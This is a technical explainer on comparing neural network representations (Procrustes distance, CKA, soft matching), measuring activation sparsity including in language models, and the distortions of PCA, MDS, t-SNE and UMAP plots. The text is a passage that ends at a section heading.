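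If one representation is the other with some components deleted, the aligned cosine is the square root of the share of variance that remains. For A and B, this is $\sqrt{100/120}$, or 0.91. Deleting A's large component and keeping the twenty small ones gives $\sqrt{20/120}$, or 0.41, while CKA gives 0.045. Procrustes therefore also gives more weight to strong components, but less steeply than CKA does. Removing a component with 1% of the variance lowers the cosine only to 0.995, even if the network's task depends on that component.

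CCA is at the other extreme because it may rescale any pattern, which in effect sets every non-zero singular value to 1. If A's twenty small singular values shrink from 1 to 0.001, the aligned cosine between the old and new versions is 0.913, but the CCA score stays at 1. The CCA score can change only when a singular value reaches exactly zero. It is then 1 if the mean covers only B's single component, and 1/21 if it covers all of A's components.

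*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) connects Procrustes alignment and CCA with a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Before the rotation, each non-zero singular value $\sigma$ becomes $\alpha\sigma+(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=1$ the singular values stay the same and the method is Procrustes alignment. At $\alpha=0$ they all equal 1, and the aligned cosine is the average canonical correlation. Values in between let a researcher choose how much differences between singular values affect the comparison. They also avoid a problem with full CCA, which divides by singular values that may be close to zero.

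### Angles, distances and the triangle inequality

Papers report the result of the alignment in several forms, and the numbers look quite different. In the table, $s$ is the aligned cosine.

| Form | Formula | Networks A and C | Representations A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned cosine | $s$ | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Angle | $\arccos s$ | 47° | 24° |
| Angular score | 1 − angle/90° | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Distance | $\sqrt{2-2s}$ | 0.80 | 0.42 |
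| Squared distance | $2-2s$ | 0.63 | 0.17 |

All five rank pairs of representations identically, though the cosine and the angular score rise with similarity while the others fall. Only the angle and the unsquared distance are metrics in the mathematical sense. A metric is zero exactly when two representations are equivalent, which here means that one is a rotated or reflected copy of the other. It is also symmetric, unlike regression scores, and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from $X$ to $Z$ is never more than the distance from $X$ to $Y$ plus the distance from $Y$ to $Z$.

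Procrustes distance obeys this rule because rotations can be chained. Suppose $Q_1$ is the best rotation of $Y$ onto $X$, and $Q_2$ the best rotation of $Z$ onto $Y$. Applying $Q_2$ and then $Q_1$ carries $Z$ towards $X$, so

$$\lVert X-ZQ_2Q_1\rVert_F\le\lVert X-YQ_1\rVert_F+\lVert YQ_1-ZQ_2Q_1\rVert_F$$

The last term equals $\lVert Y-ZQ_2\rVert_F$, since applying the same rotation to two point clouds does not change the distance between them. The right-hand side is therefore the distance from $X$ to $Y$ plus the distance from $Y$ to $Z$, and the best rotation of $Z$ onto $X$ gives a distance no larger than the left-hand side. The argument fails for maps that stretch the space, because they can change the last term.

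Subtracting a similarity from 1 does not in general produce a metric. Suppose one network separates only animals from vehicles, another separates only small things from large ones, and a third does both equally strongly. The first two have an aligned cosine of 0 with each other and 0.71 with the third, and CKA gives the same values here. If we use 1 minus the cosine as a distance, the first two networks are each 0.29 from the third but 1 from each other, which violates the triangle inequality because 1 is more than 0.29 + 0.29. The corresponding angles satisfy it, since 45° + 45° = 90°.

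The rule matters when a researcher compares many networks, because a clustering program may group two networks that both resemble a third. That grouping is justified only if the two cannot be very different from each other. Williams and colleagues checked how often common scores violate this assumption. They compared 48 regions of the mouse brain, using neurons recorded while mice watched a two-minute film clip, and artificial image classifiers from a public collection of 423,624 designs. With 1 minus the aligned cosine as the distance, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions were involved in at least one violation, as were 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of classifiers. With RSA using rank correlation, 14 of the brain pairs were involved in a violation.

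Such violations are most likely among networks close together, where 1 minus the cosine behaves like a squared distance. They also affected the results. A hierarchical clustering of the brain regions based on 1 minus the cosine was only about 85% similar to one based on the angle.

With a metric, researchers can also try to place every network at a point in one ordinary space, so that the distances between points match the distances between representations. Williams and colleagues got good results with about 20 dimensions. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for the brain regions and 10% for a sample of 2,000 classifiers. Anatomically related brain regions lay close together, and a regression on the coordinates could predict a region's place in the anatomical hierarchy.

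For the classifiers, coordinates from the first layer predicted accuracy on new images moderately well. This surprised the researchers because that layer has the same design in every network, so it can differ between networks only because of the training signals passed back from later layers. They caution, however, that the geometry of representations may be only loosely tied to the algorithm a network carries out.

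The triangle inequality is a reason to use angles, but not by itself a reason to prefer Procrustes to CKA, because the arccosine of CKA, which is the angle between two Gram matrices, also satisfies it.

### The same score without a rotation

Procrustes seems to belong with methods that match up the axes of two networks, while CKA and RSA compare tables of relations between inputs. Harvey and colleagues prove that Procrustes belongs to both groups. The aligned cosine equals normalised Bures similarity, a score computed from the Gram matrices $K=XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $L=YY^{\mathsf T}$:

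$$\frac{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\big[(K^{1/2}LK^{1/2})^{1/2}\big]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)}}$$

The two sides agree because the non-zero squared singular values of $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ are the non-zero eigenvalues of $KL$, which are also those of $K^{1/2}LK^{1/2}$. Adding the square roots of these eigenvalues gives the nuclear norm of $X^{\mathsf T}Y$, and adding the eigenvalues themselves gives the numerator of CKA. The denominators also match because the trace of a Gram matrix is the squared Frobenius norm of the representation.

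The numerator on the right comes from quantum information theory, where physicists call it fidelity and use it to measure how hard two quantum states are to tell apart. A Gram matrix determines a representation up to rotation and reflection. By a theorem from the same field, the fidelity of two Gram matrices is the greatest possible overlap between representations with those Gram matrices. Finding that overlap is the Procrustes problem, so the numerator already accounts for the best alignment without including a rotation explicitly.

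CKA and the aligned cosine use the same Gram matrices, but Harvey and colleagues found that they can differ by a factor of two or three, and the bounds relating them are loose.

### Layers of different widths

A rotation needs the same number of axes on both sides. Klabunde and colleagues describe two ways to achieve this. One adds units that are always zero to the narrower representation, as with network C. The other drops the weakest principal components of the wider one, which discards information. Adding zeros is safer because it leaves every distance between inputs unchanged. In practice neither step is necessary, because the nuclear norm of $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ is also defined for rectangular matrices. Harvey and colleagues show that the resulting distance still obeys the triangle inequality.

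A narrow layer can match only part of a wide one, which limits their aligned cosine. If the narrow layer has k units, the highest possible score is the square root of the share of the wide layer's variance that lies in its k highest-variance directions. For example, a layer with 25 units can score at most 0.5 against a layer whose variance is spread evenly over 100 directions. This limit reflects a real difference between the layers, but it makes scores hard to compare across pairs of different widths.

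The same raw distance, computed without scaling to size 1, can also mean different things for layers of different widths. Klabunde and colleagues compared a matrix of random numbers with a randomly rotated copy to which they had added noise and, as a baseline, with a copy whose rows they had shuffled so that the inputs no longer matched. They used 1,000 inputs and varied the number of units from 10 to 3,000. The mean distance rose steadily until there were as many units as inputs, then stayed flat.

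Scaling removes the growth in size, but chance scores still rise with width, as they do for CKA. For two independent matrices of random Gaussian numbers with 1,000 rows, the expected aligned cosine is about 0.08 with 10 units, 0.27 with 100, 0.75 with 1,000 and 0.92 with 3,000. Wider layers give the rotation more freedom to match unrelated points. Unrelated wide layers can therefore look further apart than narrow ones by raw distance, but more alike by aligned cosine. An aligned cosine of 0.9 means little without a chance baseline for the same numbers of inputs and units.

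### Too few inputs, noise and outliers

In *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) analyse the error from limited samples as overfitting. A researcher wants the distance over all the inputs a system might receive, but has only a sample. The rotation that best aligns the representations on that sample also fits its random variation, so the estimated distance is too small, especially when the true distance is large.

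For $N$ units and $M$ inputs, the error per unit in the squared distance provably shrinks at least as fast as roughly $N/\sqrt{M}$, but in one constructed case it shrinks only as $\sqrt{N/M}$. Halving the error may therefore take four times as many inputs, and keeping it constant when the number of units doubles may take two to four times as many.

One proposed estimator reduces the bias. The sum of the singular values is hard to estimate, but unbiased estimates exist for sums of their even powers. The method combines several of these to approximate the sum of the singular values. The user sets a limit on the bias, and a stricter limit makes the estimate more variable.

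Pospisil and colleagues tried both estimates on recordings from the visual cortex of mice that saw about 2,800 natural images twice. Because the recordings were very noisy, the researchers kept only the 80 most reliable neurons in each and compared groups of 40.

- They showed two groups different sets of 400 images, which makes the true similarity zero. The ordinary estimate was too high, and the corrected one was right on average.
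- They compared the same neurons on repeated showings of the same images, which makes the true similarity 1. Here the ordinary estimate was closer, and the confidence interval for the corrected one covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.
- They then compared different neurons responding to the same images. With 400 images the corrected estimate was near 0.5, but again with an interval covering nearly the whole range. With all the images, the true similarity was most likely between 0.25 and 0.75.

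Artificial networks have no trial-to-trial noise unless their designers add it, and researchers can usually feed them many more inputs. But Pospisil and colleagues found the same upward bias in the similarity of two large image classifiers when the sample was small. The size of the bias depended on how quickly the variance fell across successive principal components. In a small sample, one pair of networks can therefore look more similar than another just because the variance is distributed differently across components.

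Outliers also affect Procrustes, though less abruptly than they affect CKA. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs with variance spread evenly over 100 directions, moving one point by 32 times the typical distance from the centre lowers the aligned cosine between the original and altered copies to 0.95 and CKA to 0.67. Moving it by 100 times that distance lowers them to 0.71 and about 0.1. The cosine falls towards 0.01 as the point moves further still, so it is necessary to check for extreme activations even when using Procrustes.

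### What a rotation hides

Procrustes distance is designed not to depend on which units carry a signal, so it is zero between network A and the version rotated by 45 degrees. Williams and colleagues describe a stricter metric that allows only reorderings of the units, and under it those two versions have a cosine of 0.94.

Convolutional layers need a different restriction. Such a layer applies each filter at every position in an image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. If every combination of position and channel counts as a separate unit, a rotation can scramble the positions, so a layer that preserves the image's spatial layout counts as equivalent to one that jumbles it. Williams and colleagues avoid this by applying the same rotation of the channels at every position. Their version also needs fewer images. On CIFAR-10, it leveled off before reaching all 10,000 test images,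 while the distance that ignored positions was still rising.

Even a suitable rotation moves the whole space rigidly, so it cannot flatten a curved representation. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, give the example of a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled into a Swiss roll. Distances measured along the sheet are identical, but the two score as very different under Procrustes and CKA. Two sheets can also score as similar because they lie close together in space, even though one has been stretched locally and distances along it have changed.

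Their alternative, metric similarity analysis, compares how two networks stretch small steps between neighbouring inputs.

1. Describe the inputs by a few coordinates, such as the two that locate a point on a sheet. The sheet is an example of a manifold, a surface that looks flat at close range.
2. At each point, calculate the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that says how much each hidden unit changes for a small step along each coordinate. The matrix $G=J^{\mathsf T}J$ then gives the squared length of any small step as measured in the hidden layer.
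3. For two networks with matrices $G$ and $G'$, find the directions in which the ratio of squared lengths is largest and smallest. Call these ratios $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$. The local distance is $1-\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}}$.
4. Average the local distances over the inputs.

The local distance is zero if one network stretches every direction by the same factor relative to the other network. If the factor is 3 in one direction and 1 in the other, the ratios are 9 and 1 and the distance is 2/3. Rotating the hidden layer does not change the distance.

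Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino tested the method on small networks that sorted points in a square into classes. Some networks started with small random weights, which leads to "rich" learning, where training reshapes the hidden layer to suit the task. Others started with large weights, which leads to "lazy" learning, where the hidden layer stays close to its random starting state. The two types were almost perfectly similar under Procrustes. Under the new measure, they were much less similar to each other than networks of the same type trained from different random starts. The rich networks had warped the square near the boundaries between classes, a local change that barely affected the overall arrangement of the points.

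The evidence so far comes mostly from tasks with known, low-dimensional inputs. The method requires the function that the network computes, not just a table of its activations, so for brain recordings a researcher must first fit a model, usually to densely sampled data. For inputs such as photographs, where nobody knows the full manifold, researchers can use the method to examine only low-dimensional slices.

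Metric similarity analysis does not replace Procrustes either, because anything that reads the layer directly depends on where points lie in the space. A single flat boundary can separate the two ends of a flat sheet, but may not be able to once the sheet is rolled up. Metric similarity analysis treats the two sheets as identical, while Procrustes distance reflects the difference. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, with suitable normalisation, Procrustes distance limits the average distance between signals decoded from two representations.

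## What does the sparsity of activations add?

CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0 between a representation and any rotated copy of it, but the rotation can completely change how many units respond to each input. Suppose a layer has four units, and each of four images activates a different unit with a strength of 1. The representation $X$ is then the identity matrix. Now multiply it by a normalised Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and whose rows are perpendicular:

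$$Q=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}H&H\\H&-H\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Four copies of the small block $H$, the last with its signs reversed, make up the four rows and columns of $Q$, so its second row is (½, −½, ½, −½). Since $X$ is the identity, the new representation is $Q$, and every unit responds to every image with magnitude ½. Multiplying by $Q$ is a rotation, so CKA is still 1 and Procrustes distance is still 0, but the share of units active for each image rises from a quarter to 100%.

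Researchers have to compute activation sparsity separately, because no rotation-invariant measure can determine it. They also have to compute it from the raw activations, because centring turns every zero in $X$ into −0.25, and then no unit counts as silent.

### Measuring sparsity

The simplest statistic is the fraction of activations whose absolute value is above a threshold. The main alternatives need no threshold. In the formulas below, $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the absolute values of $n$ activations.

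- The Treves-Rolls ratio is $a=\left(\frac1n\sum_i r_i\right)^2\big/\,\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2$. It is 1 when all activations are equal and $1/n$ when only one is non-zero. Neuroscientists often rescale it to $(1-a)/(1-1/n)$, which runs from 0 for the densest code to 1 for the sparsest.
- Hoyer sparsity is $\left(\sqrt n-\sum_i r_i\big/\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}\right)\big/(\sqrt n-1)$ and has the same range.
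- The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, is $1-2\sum_k\frac{r_{(k)}}{\sum_i r_i}\cdot\frac{n-k+1/2}{n}$, with the activations sorted from smallest to largest. It runs from 0 to $1-1/n$.
- Excess kurtosis keeps the signs. It is the average fourth power of the activations' deviations from their mean, measured in standard deviations, minus 3. It is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

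The table gives these statistics for one row of $X$, one row of $Q$ and two other sets of activations. The fraction active is the share of activations that are not exactly zero.

| Activations | Fraction active | Treves-Rolls (rescaled) | Hoyer | Gini | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.67 |
| ½, −½, ½, −½ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
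| 1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.72 | −0.67 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 | −2.00 |

The row of $X$ is sparser than the row of $Q$ by all five statistics. Of the other two sets, (1, 1, 0, 0) is sparser by the fraction active but less sparse by the other four statistics, because those four treat responses of 0.01 as nearly silent. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) describes the same conflict for neurons with many small but non-zero responses.

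Kurtosis also gives (1, 1, 0, 0) the same value as the row of $Q$, since both are split evenly between two values and kurtosis ignores the mean. Hoyer and Treves-Rolls always rank vectors with the same number of entries in the same order of sparsity, because both depend only on the ratio $\sum r_i/\sqrt{\sum r_i^2}$. Neuroscientists designed Treves-Rolls for firing rates, which are never negative, so without absolute values the row of $Q$ gets a rescaled score of 1.33, above the supposed maximum.

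In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen statistics against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. One criterion is that duplicating every entry should not change the value, which matters when comparing layers of different widths. Duplicating the units of $X$ leaves the Gini index at 0.75 but lowers Hoyer sparsity from 1 to 0.77 and rescaled Treves-Rolls from 1 to 0.86.

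The Gini index is also less sensitive to outliers, but they still affect it. If 999 units respond with a strength of 1 and one unit responds with a strength of 1,000, rescaled Treves-Rolls is 0.997 and the Gini index is 0.50, although both would be 0 without the outlier. Extreme activations like those in some language models can therefore make a dense layer look sparse.

### Sparsity per input and sparsity per unit

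Researchers can apply any of these statistics to a row of the activation matrix to measure population sparseness (how few units respond to one input), or to a column to measure lifetime sparseness (how few inputs drive one unit).

Population sparseness and lifetime sparseness are equal in the Hadamard example, but they can differ. If one unit responds equally to all four images and the other three units don't respond, population sparseness is at its maximum because each image activates only one unit. The active unit's lifetime sparseness is 0 because its response is the same for every image. The average fraction active doesn't reveal this difference, since averaging over rows or over columns counts the same cells of the matrix and gives a quarter either way.

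The two kinds of sparseness also differ in real neurons. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* reports that, in a part of the primate visual cortex involved in recognising objects, mean kurtosis was 3.50 for single neurons across images and 12.51 for the population's responses to single images. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that the two kinds can be poorly correlated. A paper that reports "sparsity" without saying which kind is hard to compare with others.

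### Why the choice of axes can matter

Sparsity depends on the choice of axes, so it is worth measuring only if those axes are meaningful. One reason to think they are is that most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

Suppose two units respond to four inputs with (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A ReLU turns both (−1, 0) and (0, −1) into (0, 0), so later layers receive the same values for those two inputs. Rotating the original points by 45 degrees moves them to (±0.71, ±0.71), and the ReLU then maps them to four distinct points. The original and rotated representations have a Procrustes distance of 0 before the ReLU, but only the rotated one keeps all four inputs distinct after it.

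*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes privileged when something about the network encourages features to align with them, but finds that features often do not align even then. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested what encourages alignment by changing the axes along which the activation function acts. After training, activations clustered only around the new axes, which is good evidence that the activation function is responsible.

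*Contravariance Theory* proves a stronger result about pairs of ReLU networks, A and B, where at two adjacent layers a linear map plus a constant turns the values entering A's ReLUs exactly into those entering B's.

1. Each of A's units crosses zero at some boundary among the inputs. The values in the next layer change slope there, because the ReLU switches on.
2. The map between the two networks' next layers cannot remove a change of slope, so B's next layer must change slope at the same boundary.
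3. One of B's own units must therefore cross zero there, and this makes it a rescaled copy of A's unit.

The argument covers only the units that the task uses. A unit is used if the inputs fall on both sides of its boundary and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. If the task uses every unit in A's layer, each has a counterpart in B. Trained networks never match exactly, so the paper also gives approximate versions of the theorem.

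Much interpretability research depends on the axes as well. Researchers label a unit by the inputs that activate it, or switch it off to see what changes. In $X$, switching off one unit removes the response to one image and doesn't affect the others, while in $Q$ it changes the responses to all four images. If a network's axes were arbitrary, studying its units would reveal no more than studying random directions, as de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*.

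The opposing view is that axes don't matter, because the weights that read a layer can cancel a rotation just as they can cancel a stretch. For activations $X$ and readout weights $W$:

$$(XQ)(Q^{\mathsf T}W)=XW$$

This holds even for a probe with a penalty on the sum of its squared weights, because rotation does not change that sum. To detect the first image, a readout of $X$ needs one weight of 1 and a readout of $Q$ needs four weights of ½. The squared weights sum to 1 in both cases. The absolute weights sum to 1 for $X$ and 2 for $Q$, so a penalty on that sum would favour $X$.

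Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reply that this argument leaves out the nonlinearity. The next layer's weights can absorb a rotation applied after a ReLU, but in general nothing can absorb one applied before it. A ReLU layer could not output $Q$, because $Q$ has negative entries. So whether axes matter depends partly on where in the network a researcher records the activations.

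### Comparing units across two systems

Even when the axes are meaningful, two equally sparse networks can have different features. Suppose one network has a unit for animals and a unit for vehicles, and another has a unit for small things and a unit for large ones. For the cat, dog, car and truck from the earlier examples, each network has one active unit per image, and each unit responds to two images. Every sparsity statistic is the same for both networks, but their CKA is 0.

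Changes in sparsity can be misleading in a similar way. Activity in the visual cortex of young ferrets becomes less sparse as they mature, which seemed to contradict the theory that the brain learns a sparse code. Zylberberg and DeWeese ran two simulations of such learning that differed only in the initial firing thresholds and the initial strength of inhibition between neurons. Sparsity fell in one simulation and rose in the other, but both ended with similar sparsity and similar edge-detecting neurons.

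To compare individual units, a researcher needs a measure that works on pairs of systems. Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced, is the main one. Let $x_i$ be the column of responses of unit $i$ in one network and $y_j$ that of unit $j$ in the other, with $N_x$ and $N_y$ units. The soft matching distance is

$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

The entries of $P$ cannot be negative, each row sums to $1/N_x$, and each column sums to $1/N_y$. This is an optimal transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to ship goods from warehouses to shops. Each unit in the first network is a warehouse that holds $1/N_x$ of the goods, each unit in the second is a shop that receives $1/N_y$, and the cost of shipping between two units is the squared difference between their responses.

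When the networks have equally many units, the optimal plan pairs them one to one. Otherwise some units divide their share among several partners. The distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. The distance between $X$ and $Q$ is 1, because each unit differs from even its best partner by ½ on all four images.

A simpler method matches each unit to its most similar partner and lets several units share a partner, which makes wide layers look similar to almost everything. Khosla and Williams illustrate the problem with two uncorrelated networks of three units each and a third network that contains copies of all six units. The simpler method gives each small network a score of 1 against the large one, even though the small networks score 0 against each other. The correlation form of soft matching gives each small network 0.5 against the large one, because half of the large network's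 units have no good partner in that small network.

Two networks can share features and still have a low soft matching score. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units, and two networks may mix the same features differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) study this effect in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*.

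### Do networks and brains share axes?

Khosla and Williams tested for shared axes by gradually rotating one network's activations and measuring how well its units still matched those of a second network. The match between image classifiers worsened steadily as the rotation increased, whereas rotation would make no difference on average if the axes were arbitrary. This happened in early and late layers, for networks with different random starts, different designs and different training images.

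Soft matching also distinguished brain areas that linear predictivity did not. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with scans of people viewing 1,000 photographs. Linear predictivity ranked the classifiers similarly for three visual pathways. Soft matching placed the classifiers closest to the pathway that neuroscientists associate with recognising objects, as expected. But each measurement in these scans pools the activity of many neurons, so the result applies to the axes of small patches of cortex, not of single cells.

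Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that axes were consistent between people, between networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also found that these axes needed fewer active neurons than the alternatives. By contrast, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found shared locations in the brain only for roughly the ten strongest dimensions. The many weaker dimensions matched between people only after a different rotation for each person.

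If shared axes help a network do its task, training it away from them should reduce its accuracy. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers either to match the units of a reference network or to differ from them. The matching networks were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. The researchers take this as support for the idea that shared axes help, but soft matching also responds to the arrangement of the inputs, so the networks trained to differ may have lost a useful arrangement as well as useful axes.

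The most direct evidence for language models comes from de Varda and colleagues, who studied 12 models from six families using the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They used one set of sentences to pair each unit of a target with the model's most correlated unit, then measured the correlation of those pairs on other sentences. This simple matching method favours wide layers, but comparing a model with a rotated copy of itself keeps the width fixed.

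- Against other language models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation.
- Against brain scans of people reading sentences, rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.
- Against linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, rotation lowered the average correlation by between 0.018 and 0.054.

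These differences are small but consistent. With their own axes, all 12 models matched the brain better, and at least nine matched each set of linguistic features better. The best rotation the researchers found did better still for every model and target, usually by a wide margin. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that single units carry some shared structure but most of it lies in other directions.

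Training seems to create most of this preference. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of their training data, the advantage over a random rotation rose from a non-significant 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. The argument from nonlinearity doesn't directly explain this result, because the residual stream has no ReLU or similar function applied to it. De Varda and colleagues suggest Adam as an explanation. Adam is a common training procedure that scales the update to each weight separately.

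They also found that linear readouts of linguistic features relied on fewer units in the models' own axes than in rotated ones, as measured by the kurtosis of the readout weights. Sparsity in the readout is different from sparsity in the activations, because a readout can be sparse even when the activations are dense.

### How sparse are language models?

Most measurements of activation sparsity in language models concern the feed-forward part of each layer. *Prox* (2026) describes the most widely used design, which appears in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral:

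$$\text{output}=W_d\,\big(W_u x\odot\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, the $W$s are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. SiLU, $t/(1+e^{-t})$, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. For an input of −5, ReLU gives exactly 0 and SiLU gives about −0.03, so these models show almost no sparsity if we count only exact zeros.

The choice of activation function can affect how many activations are zero more than anything the model has learned. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had no sparsity with SiLU. Switching to ReLU and fine-tuning made 80% of its activations exactly zero, though the resulting model was not competitive. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared models of that size trained with each function from the start. Their final loss was about equal and the SiLU model was slightly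 more accurate on tasks, so models with very different numbers of zeros can have similar ability.

Counting near-zero values requires a threshold, and raising it either increases the measured sparsity or leaves it unchanged. A fixed threshold also means different things in different models, because some models have much larger activations than others.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of scale with a relative rule. The rule keeps the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a share $p$ of the total, then sets the rest to zero. The result still depends on $p$. For the activations (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the rule removes three when $p$ is 0.95 but only one when $p$ is 0.99.

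They therefore choose $p$ by its effect on the model. Critical sparsity is the largest share of activations they can remove while the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. They measured critical sparsity in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5, and found that it varied with several factors.

- Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity, though size alone did not determine the value.
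- Within a feed-forward layer, the product $W_ux\odot\mathrm{SiLU}(W_gx)$ tolerated the most. The SiLU output by itself did no better than the layer's input, although SiLU shrinks many values towards zero.
- Among the larger Gemma 3 models, those trained to follow instructions tolerated more than the versions without that training.
- The value depended heavily on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, it ranged from 51% on a test of resolving pronouns to 83% on a test of physical common sense.

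Critical sparsity is partly a functional measure, since it depends on the model's accuracy as well as its activations. Two models with the same distribution of activations could have different critical sparsities if one relied more on its small activations.

Szatkowski and colleagues also measured effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations occupy. It fell as models grew, in line with the rise in critical sparsity. But the SiLU outputs tolerated less sparsity than the products, even though their effective rank was about the same. Effective rank depends only on the singular values, which a rotation does not change, so it is the same for $X$ and $Q$ even though one is four times as sparse as the other.

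## What can a two-dimensional picture show, and what does it distort?

Similarity scores and sparsity statistics average over inputs, so they do not show which inputs produced the value. A scatter plot can show each input as a separate dot, with two dots close together if a network layer responds to those inputs in similar ways. Researchers can also plot many networks, using one dot for each network and positioning the dots from a table of distances between networks, such as Procrustes distances.

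Kriegeskorte and Kievit reproduce a plot of the first kind from a brain-scanning study of colour. The arrangement of colours matched how people perceive them in visual area V4 but not in V1, even though a decoder identified the colours most accurately from V1. Decoding accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) looks for comparable arrangements in language models.

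Plotting a layer's hundreds or thousands of dimensions in two always loses some information, and the plotting method determines which information is lost.

### What each method tries to preserve

Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the inputs along the first two principal components. No other linear projection onto two dimensions keeps more of the variance. In toy network A, the three units carry 16, 2 and 2 of the 20 units of variance, so a PCA plot keeps 90% of it. But the second and third components have equal variance, so the software has to pick one. If it picks the one that separates the cat from the dog, it plots the car and the truck at the same point, although they are as far apart in the network as the cat and the dog.

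Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of distances and moves the dots until the distances on the page match the table as well as possible. A common measure of the mismatch is Kruskal's Stress-1:

$$\text{Stress-1}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance on the page and $\hat d_{ij}$ is its target. In metric MDS the target is the original distance. In nonmetric MDS the targets only have to be in the same order as the original distances. A simpler version, classical MDS, gives the same plot as PCA when the distances are Euclidean.

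For network A, metric MDS puts the four images at the corners of a rectangle, with a stress of about 0.05. All four are now visible, and every distance is within about 5% of its true value. But in the picture the cat is slightly closer to one vehicle than to the other, although the two are equally far from it in the network. Which vehicle appears closer depends on where the dots started.

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep neighbours together and largely ignores longer distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure.

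1. For each input $i$, turn its distances to the other inputs into probabilities that are high for near neighbours:

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

2. Choose each width $\sigma_i$ so that the entropy of these probabilities equals $\log_2$ of a setting called the perplexity. The perplexity works as an effective number of neighbours.
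3. Make the result symmetric with $P_{ij}=(P_{i|j}+P_{j|i})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs.
4. For dots at positions $y_i$ on the page, let $Q_{ij}$ be proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$, scaled so that all the values sum to 1.
5. Move the dots to reduce $\sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log(P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$.

The last sum penalises a plot heavily for separating points that are close together in the original data, and only lightly for bringing distant points together. It has many local minima, so the picture depends on the starting positions as well as the perplexity. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends starting from a PCA plot, using a high learning rate and combining similarities at several scales.

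UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each input to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight $v_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. It then moves the dots so that their closeness on the page, $w_{ij}$, matches those weights, by reducing the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_{i<j}\big[v_{ij}\log w_{ij}+(1-v_{ij})\log(1-w_{ij})\big]$$

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. According to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), the pull is stronger in UMAP than in t-SNE, which makes UMAP's clusters tighter. UMAP's main settings are $k$ and the minimum distance between dots.

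### Ten equally distant points

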